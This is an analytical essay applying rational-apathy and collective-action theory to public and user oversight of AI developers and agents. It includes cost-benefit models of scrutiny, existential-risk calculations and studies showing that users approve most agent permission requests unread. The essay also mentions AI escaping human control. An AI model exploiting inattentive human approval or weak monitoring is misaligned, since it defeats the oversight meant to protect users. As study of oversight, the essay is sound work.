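# Rational apathy and public oversight of AI developers and agents

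## The rational-apathy argument and the case against it

Rational apathy means not scrutinising something because the effort would outweigh the expected benefit to oneself. Writers in economics and political science used the idea in the 1950s and 1960s to explain why most voters know little about policy and why large groups with a common interest often fail to act on it. It applies easily to artificial intelligence. A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable AI models and increasingly sell them as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code or booking a trip, with little supervision. Each user of these products, and each citizen affected by them, bears a small share of the risk, and almost none could change a developer's conduct alone.

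If this dispersed public keeps watch anyway, publicity alone may restrain developers a good deal. Otherwise, oversight falls to concentrated monitors, who have enough at stake or enough influence to make scrutiny worthwhile, or to delegated monitors, bodies that scrutinise on behalf of many people.

### Downs and Olson

The American economist Anthony Downs gave the argument its standard form in his book *An Economic Theory of Democracy*. *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs 1957), an article that previewed the book, starts from the rule that more information is worth getting only if the benefit outweighs what the voter gives up for it. He mostly gives up time, since even free facts take time to absorb. The benefit is whatever he gains by picking the party that would serve him best. But unless his vote decides the election, picking correctly gains him nothing, because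 the same party takes office either way. With millions of voters, the chance that his vote is decisive is tiny, and so is the expected benefit of being informed. Downs held that this is true however much the voter would lose under the wrong party, a claim that catastrophic risk makes somewhat harder to defend. He concluded that political ignorance is "a highly rational response to the facts of political life" and not a sign of poor citizenship.

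When most voters know which policies serve them, a government has to follow those policies or lose office, and everyone in the majority gains, including those who stayed uninformed. In a passage of the book that DBx (2017) quoted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, Downs described the single vote as "lost in a sea of other votes", which gives each person a motive to shirk his share of the work of becoming informed. Economists call it free-riding when people enjoy the benefit of others' effort without contributing to it. The usual solution is compulsion, as when the state taxes everyone to pay for defence. Downs thought compulsion would fail here because no government can readily measure how well informed a person is, nobody agrees on how much each citizen ought to know, and the intrusion would probably do people more harm than good.

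The argument applies to AI users much as it does to voters. Someone who wants a chatbot company to handle personal data more carefully has to read its policies and published safety tests, and may still not be able to tell how careful it is, because AI products are partly credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. If the company does improve, every user benefits, including those who read nothing.

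Another American economist, Mancur Olson, extended the reasoning from voters to groups of every kind. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argued against the common assumption that people who share an interest will act together to further it. Olson used a competitive market as his model. All the producers in an industry would like a higher price, but each also gains by selling more, so output rises and the price falls. A producer who held back alone would sell less and still face the low price. For the same reason, he would not pay dues to a lobby campaigning for price supports, since his dues would make no visible difference and he would benefit from the supports whether or not he paid. Olson stressed that this holds even when everyone in the industry is convinced that the campaign is in their interest. He answered critics who thought loyalty or ideology would lead people to contribute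 by pointing out that the nation-state commands more loyalty than any lobby and still has to levy taxes.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom noted that this claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The label slightly overstates the book's claim, because Olson allowed that a large group will act if its members face compulsion or receive "selective incentives", which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributed. Small groups can also act without either. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough to provide the shared benefit alone. In an "intermediate" group, nobody does, but the members are few enough to notice who is shirking. The common interest fails to produce any action by itself only in a "latent" group, where no single contribution is noticeable. The same argument appears in company law, where each small shareholder would bear the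 cost of challenging a bad manager but receive only a tiny part of the gain.

However, a large public need not be entirely a latent group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a much smaller subgroup may gain enough to pay for the common good even if nobody else helps. Its members then have a free-rider problem of their own, and they can't punish outsiders by withholding the good without also depriving themselves. Still, this is how a few large customers might come to provide scrutiny that benefits millions of ordinary users.

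### The monitoring test

The whole argument fits into one inequality. An actor monitors a developer when

pB + s > c

Here p is the chance that the actor's own scrutiny changes the developer's conduct, B is what the actor would gain from that change, and c is the time and money that scrutinising takes. The actor also gains s from scrutinising, whatever the result, in forms such as interest, pride, an audience or a salary.

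Suppose a user would gain $50 a year from a change in the developer's conduct and has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing it about. Her expected gain is $0.00005 a year, while the reading takes $150 worth of her time. She will not read unless s makes up nearly all of the $150. Even if she were certain to succeed, she would need three years of benefits to recover the cost.

But if ten million users would each gain $50 from the change, her reading has an expected value to the group of $500 a year, more than three times what it costs her. The break-even point is three million users. Her reading is therefore worthwhile for the group but not for her, which is the gap Downs described when he called an informed electorate "collectively rational, but individually irrational".

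Now suppose a company has $20 million exposed to an AI developer's mistakes, and a change in the developer's conduct would remove the exposure. The company has a 5 percent chance of obtaining the change, and an audit costs $200,000. Its expected gain is $1 million, five times the cost of the audit, so it goes ahead even if s is zero. It would do so even if its chance of success were just over 1 percent. Compared with the user, the company has 400,000 times as much to gain and 50,000 times the chance of success, while its costs are only about 1,300 times higher.

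These figures are invented, and they are somewhat suspect because B counts only what the monitor itself gains. A company that negotiates a refund clause for its own losses protects only itself, and its calculation leaves out third-party harm, which falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customer. Olson expected something like this, since he thought even small groups usually make less effort than would be best for all their members.

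The other doubt concerns p. A single vote matters only when an election is nearly tied, but if one user discovers that an agent leaks passwords and publishes the proof, that may be enough. One in a million may be a fair estimate for the typical user, but p probably varies widely, from close to zero for most people to substantial for a few with technical skill or a large following. Downs allowed for such people, since he thought a rational person might become well informed in order to influence other people's votes or lobby the government.

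### Why people pay attention anyway

The case against rational apathy begins with a point that Downs himself conceded. He observed that every society supplies its members with "free" information, such as talk with colleagues, the newspaper at the barber's, and the radio in the car. People take it in without setting out to learn anything, so he left it out of the cost of becoming informed. He concluded only that seeking more than this free information is a waste for most citizens. If the evening news reports that an AI agent has deleted a customer's files, learning about it costs the viewer almost nothing. If c is ten cents instead of $150, learning about it is worthwhile for a viewer who values satisfying their curiosity at eleven cents.

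There is also good reason to think s is often well above zero. Downs listed simple enjoyment as a reason to follow politics. The philosophers Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky went further and argued that people vote largely to express what they believe, which satisfies them no matter who wins. Similarly, a person who posts an angry message about an AI company feels relief whether or not the company notices. Many people also vote for the good of others, in which case B is larger than their own share.

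This can explain attention and perhaps protest, but it is less help in explaining the dull parts of oversight. Denouncing a company can be satisfying, but reading its test results seldom is, so s will tend to be high for expression and low for checking.

A stronger reply is that people don't need to check most of the time. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways the US Congress oversees government agencies. In a "police patrol", legislators look for misconduct themselves. With a "fire alarm", they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and they step in when someone does. A legislature that relies on alarms looks idle but keeps control. According to Bawn, in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, the prospect of an alarm deters some misconduct, and Congress can make complaining easier for the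 groups it most wants to hear from.

Waiting for alarms also changes the citizen's calculation. Someone who responds to two alarms a year, for an hour each, spends two hours instead of the 52 that a weekly hour of patrolling takes. Those two hours also come when others are paying attention and the developer is more likely to give way. So c falls and p may well rise.

In *Changing Concepts of Democracy*, a 1998 talk at MIT, the sociologist Michael Schudson based an account of citizenship on this kind of watching. He presented California's 1996 voter guide as the absurd end point of the belief that every citizen should study every question, which he traced to American reforms made between about 1880 and 1910. Before the reforms, men voted to affirm the local gentry or support their party, and no one expected them to know much about policy. The reforms made politics more rational but much less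 popular, and turnout fell from 75 or 80 percent in the late nineteenth century to under 50 percent in the 1920s. Schudson proposed instead a "monitorial" citizen, who scans the headlines and can mobilise when something looks wrong. He compared such citizens to parents beside a swimming pool, who seem to be doing nothing but are "poised for action". They leave the rest to specialists, much as they rely on dairies and inspectors to see that milk is pasteurised.

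If Schudson is right, a survey which finds that most people know little about AI companies does not show that they are indifferent. They may be watching for trouble, like the parent at the pool. But that parent can see the child, knows what trouble looks like, and can reach the water in seconds. The public cannot see inside a developer's testing, and may not know what to do about a problem once it hears of one. Schudson admitted that there is "no assurance" that monitorial citizens know what to do with what they know.

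Alarms also depend on someone to raise them. Bawn pointed out that the groups that complain about an agency are by definition affected by its decisions, which gives them reason to slant their reports. A harm spread thinly over people who have not noticed it may produce no complaint. Professionals are not always watching, either. Seifter (2018) found that American state agencies are on the whole less transparent than federal ones, and that watchdog groups and a shrinking state press pay them less attention. A model of oversight that works in Washington can therefore fail in a state capital because nobody is there to raise the alarm.

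Once an alarm sounds, somebody has to judge whether it is real and respond. Individual legislators may free-ride by leaving the work to a colleague, and public interest tends to fade after the event that roused it, which Downs later called the issue-attention cycle. Judging an alarm is hard when the party under scrutiny knows far more than its overseers. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) described scholars as divided on this problem. Some assumed that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating to them amounts to giving up control, while others took the wide use of oversight as a sign that it works. AI developers' advantage in expertise over the public is at least as large as an agency's over Congress.

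The economist Bryan Caplan offered a different reply to the optimists. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), he granted that people hold political opinions, often strong ones, but doubted that the opinions are any good. People prefer some beliefs because they are flattering or please their friends. Someone who is wrong about the brakes on his own car suffers the consequences, but being wrong about tariffs does him almost no harm, since his single vote does not set the tariff, so he is free to believe what he likes. Caplan called this rational irrationality.

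Caplan's diagnosis is more worrying than plain ignorance. If uninformed voters err at random, their mistakes roughly cancel out in a large electorate, and a well-informed minority can tip the result. Caplan argues that voters err in the same direction, in which case adding more of them does not help. Because p is small, an individual gains little from study and also loses little by being wrong. And s, which was supposed to keep the public paying attention, does not depend on being right. People might be enraged by a chatbot's tasteless joke and bored by a security flaw that exposes their bank details. But Caplan's evidence came from beliefs about economics, so it doesn't settle whether popular beliefs about AI lean in one direction, or which direction that would be.

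### Three things people call apathy

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "apathy", which can cover ignorance, false belief and inaction. If a company's AI agent leaked private files, for example, a newspaper might call three very different customers apathetic. The first has not heard of the leak and has no view of the company. The second is sure that the company sold the files to advertisers, when the cause was a software fault. The third has read about the fault and thinks the company should pay for outside audits, but has just renewed his subscription without writing to anyone.

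Downs's argument explains the customer with no opinion, as well as thin, half-informed opinions picked up from free information. Caplan explains how the customer with the false story can be so confident. Olson explains the customer who renewed, who knows what he wants and still does nothing. A poll in which a large majority favours stricter rules for AI is good evidence that people have opinions, but no evidence that those opinions are well informed or that anyone will act on them. To judge whether people will act, one would need to know the issue's salience, meaning how much it affects what they think about and do, as distinct from the answer they give when asked.

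The remedies differ as well. A plain-language safety label lowers c and might help the customer who has not heard of the leak. It does not help the customer who renewed, because he already has the information. He needs either a better chance of making a difference or a selective incentive to join others who are trying. The customer who believes the false story may well ignore the label, since being wrong does him so little harm.

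### Handing the work to someone else

If scrutiny is worth it for the group but not for any one member, the obvious solution is for one body to do it for everyone. The standard analysis of this arrangement concerns banks. Diamond, in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, asked why people lend their savings to a bank, which then lends to firms, when they could lend to the firms directly. Banks and other intermediaries supplied more than half of firms' external funds in the United States, Japan, Britain, Germany and France between 1970 and 1985. An argument related to the free-news argument partly motivated the research. The economist Fischer Black had written in 1975 that stock prices reveal so much that many of the historic roles of banks were obsolete, and Diamond (2025) recalled in his Nobel lecture that this led him to look for a role they might still have.

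He found it in the cost of checking. A borrower knows how his business is doing, but his lenders don't. Suppose each of m lenders can find out at a cost of K. If they all check, they spend mK to learn the same thing. If each leaves it to the others, nobody checks. A bank can check once for all of them, at a cost of K, but the lenders then have to give the bank an incentive to do the work, which costs D. Delegation beats separate checking when K + D is less than mK.

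If ten thousand users each spent $150 reading the document in the earlier example, they would spend $1.5 million in total. One competent reader could do it for $150, or 1.5 cents per user. But hardly any of those users would have read the document, so the harder comparison is with no scrutiny at all. K + D also has to be less than the harm that the scrutiny prevents.

A delegate can also have more effect than the people it acts for. *Monitoring*, a set of lecture slides by Martinez-Miera (2025), lists what a bank can do to a borrower: inspect its balance sheet, hold it to the terms of the loan, share its record with other lenders, and use its expertise to make a credible threat to sue. In the monitoring test, the bank raises p as well as spreading c.

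That leaves D, the problem of who watches the watcher. Diamond (1984), in *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring*, solved it with a debt contract and diversification. The bank promises its depositors a fixed sum and goes through a costly bankruptcy if it cannot pay. Depositors don't need to inspect the bank's loans, because they can see whether they got their money. With a single loan, however, a diligent bank might fail through bad luck. The lecture notes *Banks as Information Producers* work through the case of one loan, then two, then the general case. As a bank adds independent loans, good luck on some offsets bad luck on others, and its overall return becomes predictable. A diligent bank then almost never fails, so the cost per loan of keeping it honest shrinks towards zero.

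Neither half of the solution applies neatly to AI. A depositor can tell whether the bank has paid, but a citizen who hears that an inspector found nothing wrong with a new model cannot tell how thorough or competent the inspection was. A monitor of AI also lacks a large pool of independent cases in which luck averages out. There are only a few leading developers, and they build their systems in broadly similar ways, so a monitor that misses a flaw in one model may well miss it in the others.

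Somebody therefore has to watch the monitor, and each of the people it serves has the usual weak incentive to do so. This is at least less work than watching the developers directly, and alarms from rival monitors or the monitor's own staff can help here too. It gets harder when the monitor relies on the developer for money or access to its models, because the monitor could lose these by being thorough.

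## Whether a risk of catastrophe changes the sum for one citizen

The rational-apathy argument assumes that each person has little to lose. That assumption is reasonable for a leaked password, but it seems plainly wrong for human extinction. Some researchers think advanced AI could kill everyone, either because somebody uses it to design a virus or because it escapes human control. Many of them regard this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with extreme losses. But if it happened, each citizen would lose her life, so each would seem to have ample reason to keep watch.

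In the monitoring test (pB + s > c), the objection is that B is enormous. Downs thought the size of B hardly mattered because p is so close to zero. Whether he was right depends on how large B can get and whether it includes other people's losses.

### One's own life

Governments put a price on small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death, and economists call that amount the value of a statistical life. The Stanford economist Charles Jones noted in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that US agencies routinely use values of $10 million or more. The example below uses $13 million and the actual population, and its other figures are assumptions.

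Suppose better oversight of AI developers would cut a citizen's risk of death by 1 percentage point. At $13 million per statistical life, that is worth $130,000 to her. Suppose learning about the issue and pressing for the change would take $200 worth of her time, and she has a 1-in-10-million chance of being decisive. The expected benefit to her of making the effort is then 1.3 cents.

Her stake is 2,600 times that of the chatbot user who stood to gain $50, but the expected value of her effort is still too small to justify it, by a factor of about 15,000. Even if AI were certain to kill her and oversight were certain to save her, her effort would be worth only $1.30. That is the $13 million value of a statistical life multiplied by 1 in 10 million, the most her effort could change her chance of dying. The value of a statistical life is meant for small changes in risk like this one, so it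 applies here even though most people would give everything they own to avoid certain death.

She would need about a 1-in-650 chance of being decisive for $200 of effort to be worthwhile. A senator may have that chance, as one of 100 people voting on a bill, and so may a senior employee at an AI company who can delay a release or take evidence to a regulator. For them, the risk of catastrophe can make scrutiny worthwhile even if they care only about themselves. Downs's claim holds up well for nearly everyone else, because a person has only one life to lose, and that limits her personal stake too much to make up for a p of 1 in 10 million.

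### Other people's lives

The philosopher Derek Parfit agreed that a selfish person can't justify voting by its effect on the result, but thought that someone who cares about other people often can. Parfit (1984), in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, used an estimate that a voter in a large, closely contested US state had a 1-in-100-million chance of deciding a presidential election. There were then about 200 million Americans, so the expected benefit of a vote was twice the average gain per American from the better candidate winning. Voting is therefore worthwhile if that average gain is more than half the burden of voting.

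In *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan separated what a voter gains for herself from what she thinks everyone else gains, which she may discount heavily. In a larger country her vote is less likely to be decisive, but the result affects more people. These effects roughly cancel, so the expected benefit of voting need not shrink as the electorate grows.

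The same step changes the result in the AI example. Suppose the citizen gives each of the 340 million people in the United States one-thousandth of the weight she gives herself, so that together they count 340,000 times as much as she does. If each of them also gains $130,000 from a 1-point cut in risk, the total is worth about $44 billion to her. A 1-in-10-million chance of securing that cut is worth about $4,400, or 22 times the cost of her effort.

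This does not require much altruism. Someone who values a stranger's welfare at one-thousandth of her own would give up a dollar only if strangers gained at least a thousand dollars. In this example, she would break even with a weight of only about 1 in 22,000.

A citizen with a 1-in-10-million chance of bringing about a 1-point cut in risk has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe, which may still be worth acting on. In a 1981 letter, *Correspondence*, Parfit replied to two essays in favor of ignoring such chances. He allowed that a person might reasonably disregard a one-in-a-million risk of causing a single death, but said a nuclear engineer should certainly think about an equally small risk of causing a million deaths. In the 1984 version he added that a reactor has many components, and that if engineers ignored a one-in-a-million daily chance of disaster from each,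 there would fairly soon be a disaster. Similarly, a public of 340 million who each dismissed a tiny chance of helping could together lose a large one.

I find a different assumption in the example harder to defend on behalf of the citizen: that she is pushing in the right direction.

If she has a 60 percent chance of backing a change that reduces the risk and a 40 percent chance of backing one that raises it by as much, her effort is worth only $880, and if she is guessing, it is worth nothing. Caplan's argument that voters err in the same direction is more troubling for a citizen who counts other people than for a selfish one, because counting other people also multiplies the damage from a mistake.

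Experts do not agree on the right direction either. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, two prominent computer scientists on opposite sides, both treated human extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. A citizen who shares their values still has to decide who is right before she knows what to press for.

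Oversight could also lead to deaths by delaying useful technology. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. People should accept a 33 percent risk under one standard assumption about how they value extra income, but 2 percent or less if extra income matters less to people who are already rich. If AI also halved death rates, even the more cautious people would accept a risk of about 25 percent. So a rule that cut the risk from AI by 1 percentage point but delayed a cure for cancer might leave the citizen worse off.

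### The chance of being decisive

The 1-in-10-million figure comes from *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (2009), in which Gelman, Silver and Edlin used polls from the week before the 2008 US presidential election. For each state, they estimated the chance that a candidate would need that state to win, then multiplied it by the chance that the state's vote would be tied in that case. A voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado had about a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding the election, and the national average was 1 in 60 million. For the 2016 election, Gelman (2016) estimated the chance at between about 1 in a million in the most favourable places and almost zero in Oklahoma or Maryland.

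Jason Brennan, a philosopher who doubts that people have a duty to vote, once used a far lower estimate. He modelled each voter as a weighted coin. If 122 million people vote and each has a 50.5 percent chance of choosing the leading candidate, the chance of a tie is less than 1 in 10 to the power of 2,659, which is too low for any plausible amount of concern for others to offset.

In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, Barnett (2020) showed that the coin model goes wrong because so many independent coins make the leader practically certain to win, whereas real leaders sometimes lose. Barnett imagined a voter with a million fellow citizens, all of whom vote, and an underdog with a 10 percent chance of winning. He assumed that in at least half of upsets, the leader gets 45 to 50 percent of the vote. There is then at least a 5 percent chance of a result in this range, which contains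 about 50,000 possible vote counts. A tie is at least as likely as any other count in the range because it is nearest to the expected result, so its chance is at least 5 percent divided by 50,000, or 1 in a million. More generally, when the underdog has a 10 percent chance of winning, a voter's chance of breaking a tie is at least about one divided by the number of citizens.

Brennan (2020), in *The Probability of Being Decisive and the Ethics of Voting*, called Barnett's paper "great" but added that people now generally use the estimates of Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, though these have critics too. He had said in an earlier post, *On the Probability of Being Decisive* (2012), that his case against a duty to vote did not depend on the coin model.

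In the AI example, whether the citizen's effort is worthwhile depends on which probability estimate is used. At the 2008 average of 1 in 60 million, her effort is worth about $740, still well above its $200 cost. At 1 in 340 million, Barnett's minimum for a country of that size, it is worth $130, so she should stay at home unless she cares a little more about strangers than the example assumes.

Citizens also don't vote directly on whether to oversee AI developers. A vote for a candidate, or a letter to one, leads to oversight only if the candidate keeps a promise, the legislature passes a law and the developer obeys it. If each step has an even chance, p falls to an eighth of its former value, which reduces $740 to about $90.

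On the other hand, the example leaves out most of the people at risk. Parfit ignored foreigners for simplicity, but an AI that killed everyone would kill them too. If the citizen gives the world's 8 billion people the same small weight, the benefit grows about 24-fold and the $90 becomes about $2,200. Altruism therefore defeats the argument for apathy under a fairly wide range of assumptions, provided the citizen is more likely to help than to do harm, but a larger personal stake does not defeat it under any of them.

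### What everyone would pay together

In his paper on spending against existential risk, Jones considered the problem for society as a whole. He began with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that amount would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP annually if the spending eliminated the risk.

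The paper's model assumes that, without spending to reduce the risk, there is a 1 percent chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of this risk, and no amount could remove more than half. People in the model care only about themselves, not future generations. On these assumptions, Jones found that the best policy was to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year. He then varied the assumptions across 10 million simulations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs. In 33 percent, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

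The 15.8 percent looks too high on Jones's own figures. Over ten years it adds up to about 1.6 years' GDP, or $134,000 per person. In the March 2025 draft, this spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, and at $10 million per life that reduction is worth only $33,000 per person. The model appears to count only one year of the spending instead of ten. If so, the case for large budgets depends even more on finding cheap ways to reduce the risk. Jones told Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

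Even on the simpler calculation, an effort can be well worth making collectively but not individually. Suppose all 340 million Americans each put in $200 of effort and together achieved the 1-point cut in risk. Their effort would cost $68 billion and gain them about $44 trillion, or 650 times as much. Yet a selfish citizen deciding whether to join them would compare her $200 with an expected return of 1.3 cents.

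### Why people may neglect it anyway

Even people who care about others may not respond to a catastrophe as the calculation recommends. The American legal scholar Jonathan Wiener called this the "tragedy of the uncommons". In the tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery, and can usually watch it decline. Wiener was concerned with disasters so rare that nobody alive has experienced one. People judge risks partly by how easily they can recall examples, so a disaster without precedent attracts little concern. A public that waits for alarms would have to learn from smaller accidents, if there are any, because an extinction would leave nobody to respond. Wiener also pointed out that the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from causing a disaster that would destroy the courts.

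His remaining reason was numbness to large numbers, which affects the altruistic calculation. That calculation multiplies a little concern for each person by 340 million, but feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of people. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues, people valued aid that would save 4,500 refugees more when the refugees came from a camp of 11,000 than when they came from a camp of 250,000. They seem to have responded to the proportion saved as well as the number. A one-percentage-point cut in risk also sounds small, although across 340 million people it prevents 3.4 million expected deaths. If a citizen's concern for the whole country feels only 1,000 times as strong as her concern for herself, her effort is worth $13 to her instead of $4,400.

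People may at least come to believe the risk is large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 50 to 70 percent.

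The rise in the median makes the shift look larger than it was. People chose from ranges, and the median moved up by one range, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. The average rose by only about 6 points, and 61 percent of people did not change their answer. Those who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of these 15 people, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

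These people chose to attend an evening talk about extinction, so their answers cannot show what the public believes or how it would react to the same arguments. There was no comparison group, and the second survey came straight after the event, when some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The surveys also included no question about whether anyone planned to act. If oversight could remove all of the 20 points by which the median rose, that rise would make a selfish attendee's effort worth only 26 cents more.

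Broader surveys give lower estimates, though the ones that Kestin and Soares used for comparison are now two or three years old. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a nearly identical question about extinction or permanent loss of human power. Their median estimate was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the average to 16.2 percent. In July 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 70 percent agreed. About 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. People can agree without thinking extinction is likely, since someone who puts the chance at 1 percent could reasonably want governments to work on it. Agreeing also requires no sacrifice, so it doesn't show whether a person would give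 up $200 worth of time.

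## People who approve an AI agent's actions without checking them

An AI agent may stop to ask for permission before it runs a command, deletes a file or sends an email. The user then has to decide, often dozens of times a day, whether to spend time reading the request before clicking "approve".

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Four of them relied at least some of the time on frequent requests for permission. These requests can be hard to judge. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an agent asks to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

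### The first request and the hundredth

Here, p in the monitoring test (pB + s > c) is the chance that reading a request changes what the agent does. Unlike a voter, who is one of millions, the user decides alone, and the agent normally doesn't act if she refuses. So p depends only on how likely the action is to be harmful and how likely she is to notice. If users still approve requests without checking them, the reason can't be that one person makes no difference.

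In a simulation by Yan (2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*), 34 people who had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions spent an average of 142 seconds doing so, or about 8 seconds per request. At $45 an hour, 8 seconds is worth 10 cents. Suppose one request in 1,000 would cost the user $500 in lost work, and she catches 60 percent of harmful requests when she reads them, about the same share as Yan's participants caught. Reading a request then saves her an average of 30 cents, three times the value of the time it takes.

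By the hundredth request, the agent has made 99 harmless ones, which is weaker evidence than it feels. If her original estimate carried as much weight as having seen one harmful request in 1,000, another 99 harmless ones would lower it only to 1 in 1,099, and reading the request would still be worth 27 cents. She would need to see about 2,000 harmless requests before reading stopped being worthwhile.

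The interruption is a better reason to stop. If each request breaks her concentration for a minute, it costs her another 75 cents, and she would do better to turn the requests off. But a user who leaves them on and clicks "approve" without looking is still interrupted and gains nothing from it. Under the monitoring test, reading requests or turning them off can make sense, but clicking through them is hard to justify unless a glance is enough to pick out the few worth reading.

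### What users do

Users approve 97 percent of the permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93 percent. Neither figure is strong evidence by itself that users approve requests without checking them, because someone who read every request carefully would also approve 97 percent if only 3 percent were bad. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably routine.

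A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62 percent of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default for individual and team subscribers, so in most of their new sessions the agent no longer asks them about each action.

To see whether people would notice a harmful request, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a practice environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests. If the user in the example spent 8 seconds on her hundredth request and caught harmful ones at the 5 percent rate, her effort would be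 worth about 2 cents. However, the testers may have stopped reading the requests rather than read them badly, in which case reading would still have been worthwhile.

Developers at work might not do so badly. The testers had none of their own files at stake, so B was close to zero and the monitoring test predicts that they would approve requests without checking them. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers to begin with. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check. However, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

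Yan's participants, who did not work in software, were much more alert. Seven of the 18 actions in the simulation went beyond what the user had asked for, and people who decided on each action individually refused 59.6 percent of these. They approved 94 percent of the actions that the task required, so they weren't refusing at random. But the session was short, the requests were in plain language, and more than a third of them deserved a refusal. Someone who sees one dangerous command among hundreds of routine ones has much less reason to expect it.

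Developers describe themselves as fairly careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee called careful reading "exhausting", and another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. The true share of careful readers is probably below 48 percent, since people tend to overstate how diligent they are.

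An older study of licence terms avoided this problem by recording what people did. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Opening it took only a click, so most of the effort must have been in reading and understanding it.

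The study tested the idea that a few careful buyers protect everyone. If enough customers read the terms and the seller can't tell which ones do, the seller has to keep the terms fair for all. One or two readers per 1,000 customers is probably too few. A careful user of an AI agent protects others even less, because refusing a bad request protects her own files but doesn't change anyone else's agent unless she reports the problem. She does have more reason to read the agent's requests than a software shopper has to read a licence, which the shopper can decline but can't change.

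### Giving up, or supervising differently

A user who stops checking each action may have stopped supervising the agent, or she may have found a cheaper way to do it. The second reading, which resembles "fire alarm" oversight, has some support from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew on millions of interactions. People with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of them. Among those with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers. (A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent stopping.)

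Anthropic took this as a sign of active monitoring. But some of the increase is probably mechanical, because users who approve every step can refuse a bad one and have little need to interrupt. The comparison is also between newer and older accounts, and people who distrust agents may stop using them before reaching 750 sessions. Users interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information in 32 percent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. These are good reasons to interrupt, but they mostly concern the quality of the work and are weak evidence that users would notice a leaked password.

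Other evidence shows that users keep paying attention to the work. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3 percent of its individual permission requests. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 programming sessions from developers who had agreed to share them publicly. In the sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted in only 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns but objected to the result after about 46 percent of their prompts, usually by correcting it or reporting a failure. These users were early adopters, and a language model classified their objections.

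Interviews suggest that some of this supervision is deliberate. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it and reviewed the results. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Skimming requests to read files and studying requests to delete them is a sensible use of a user's time.

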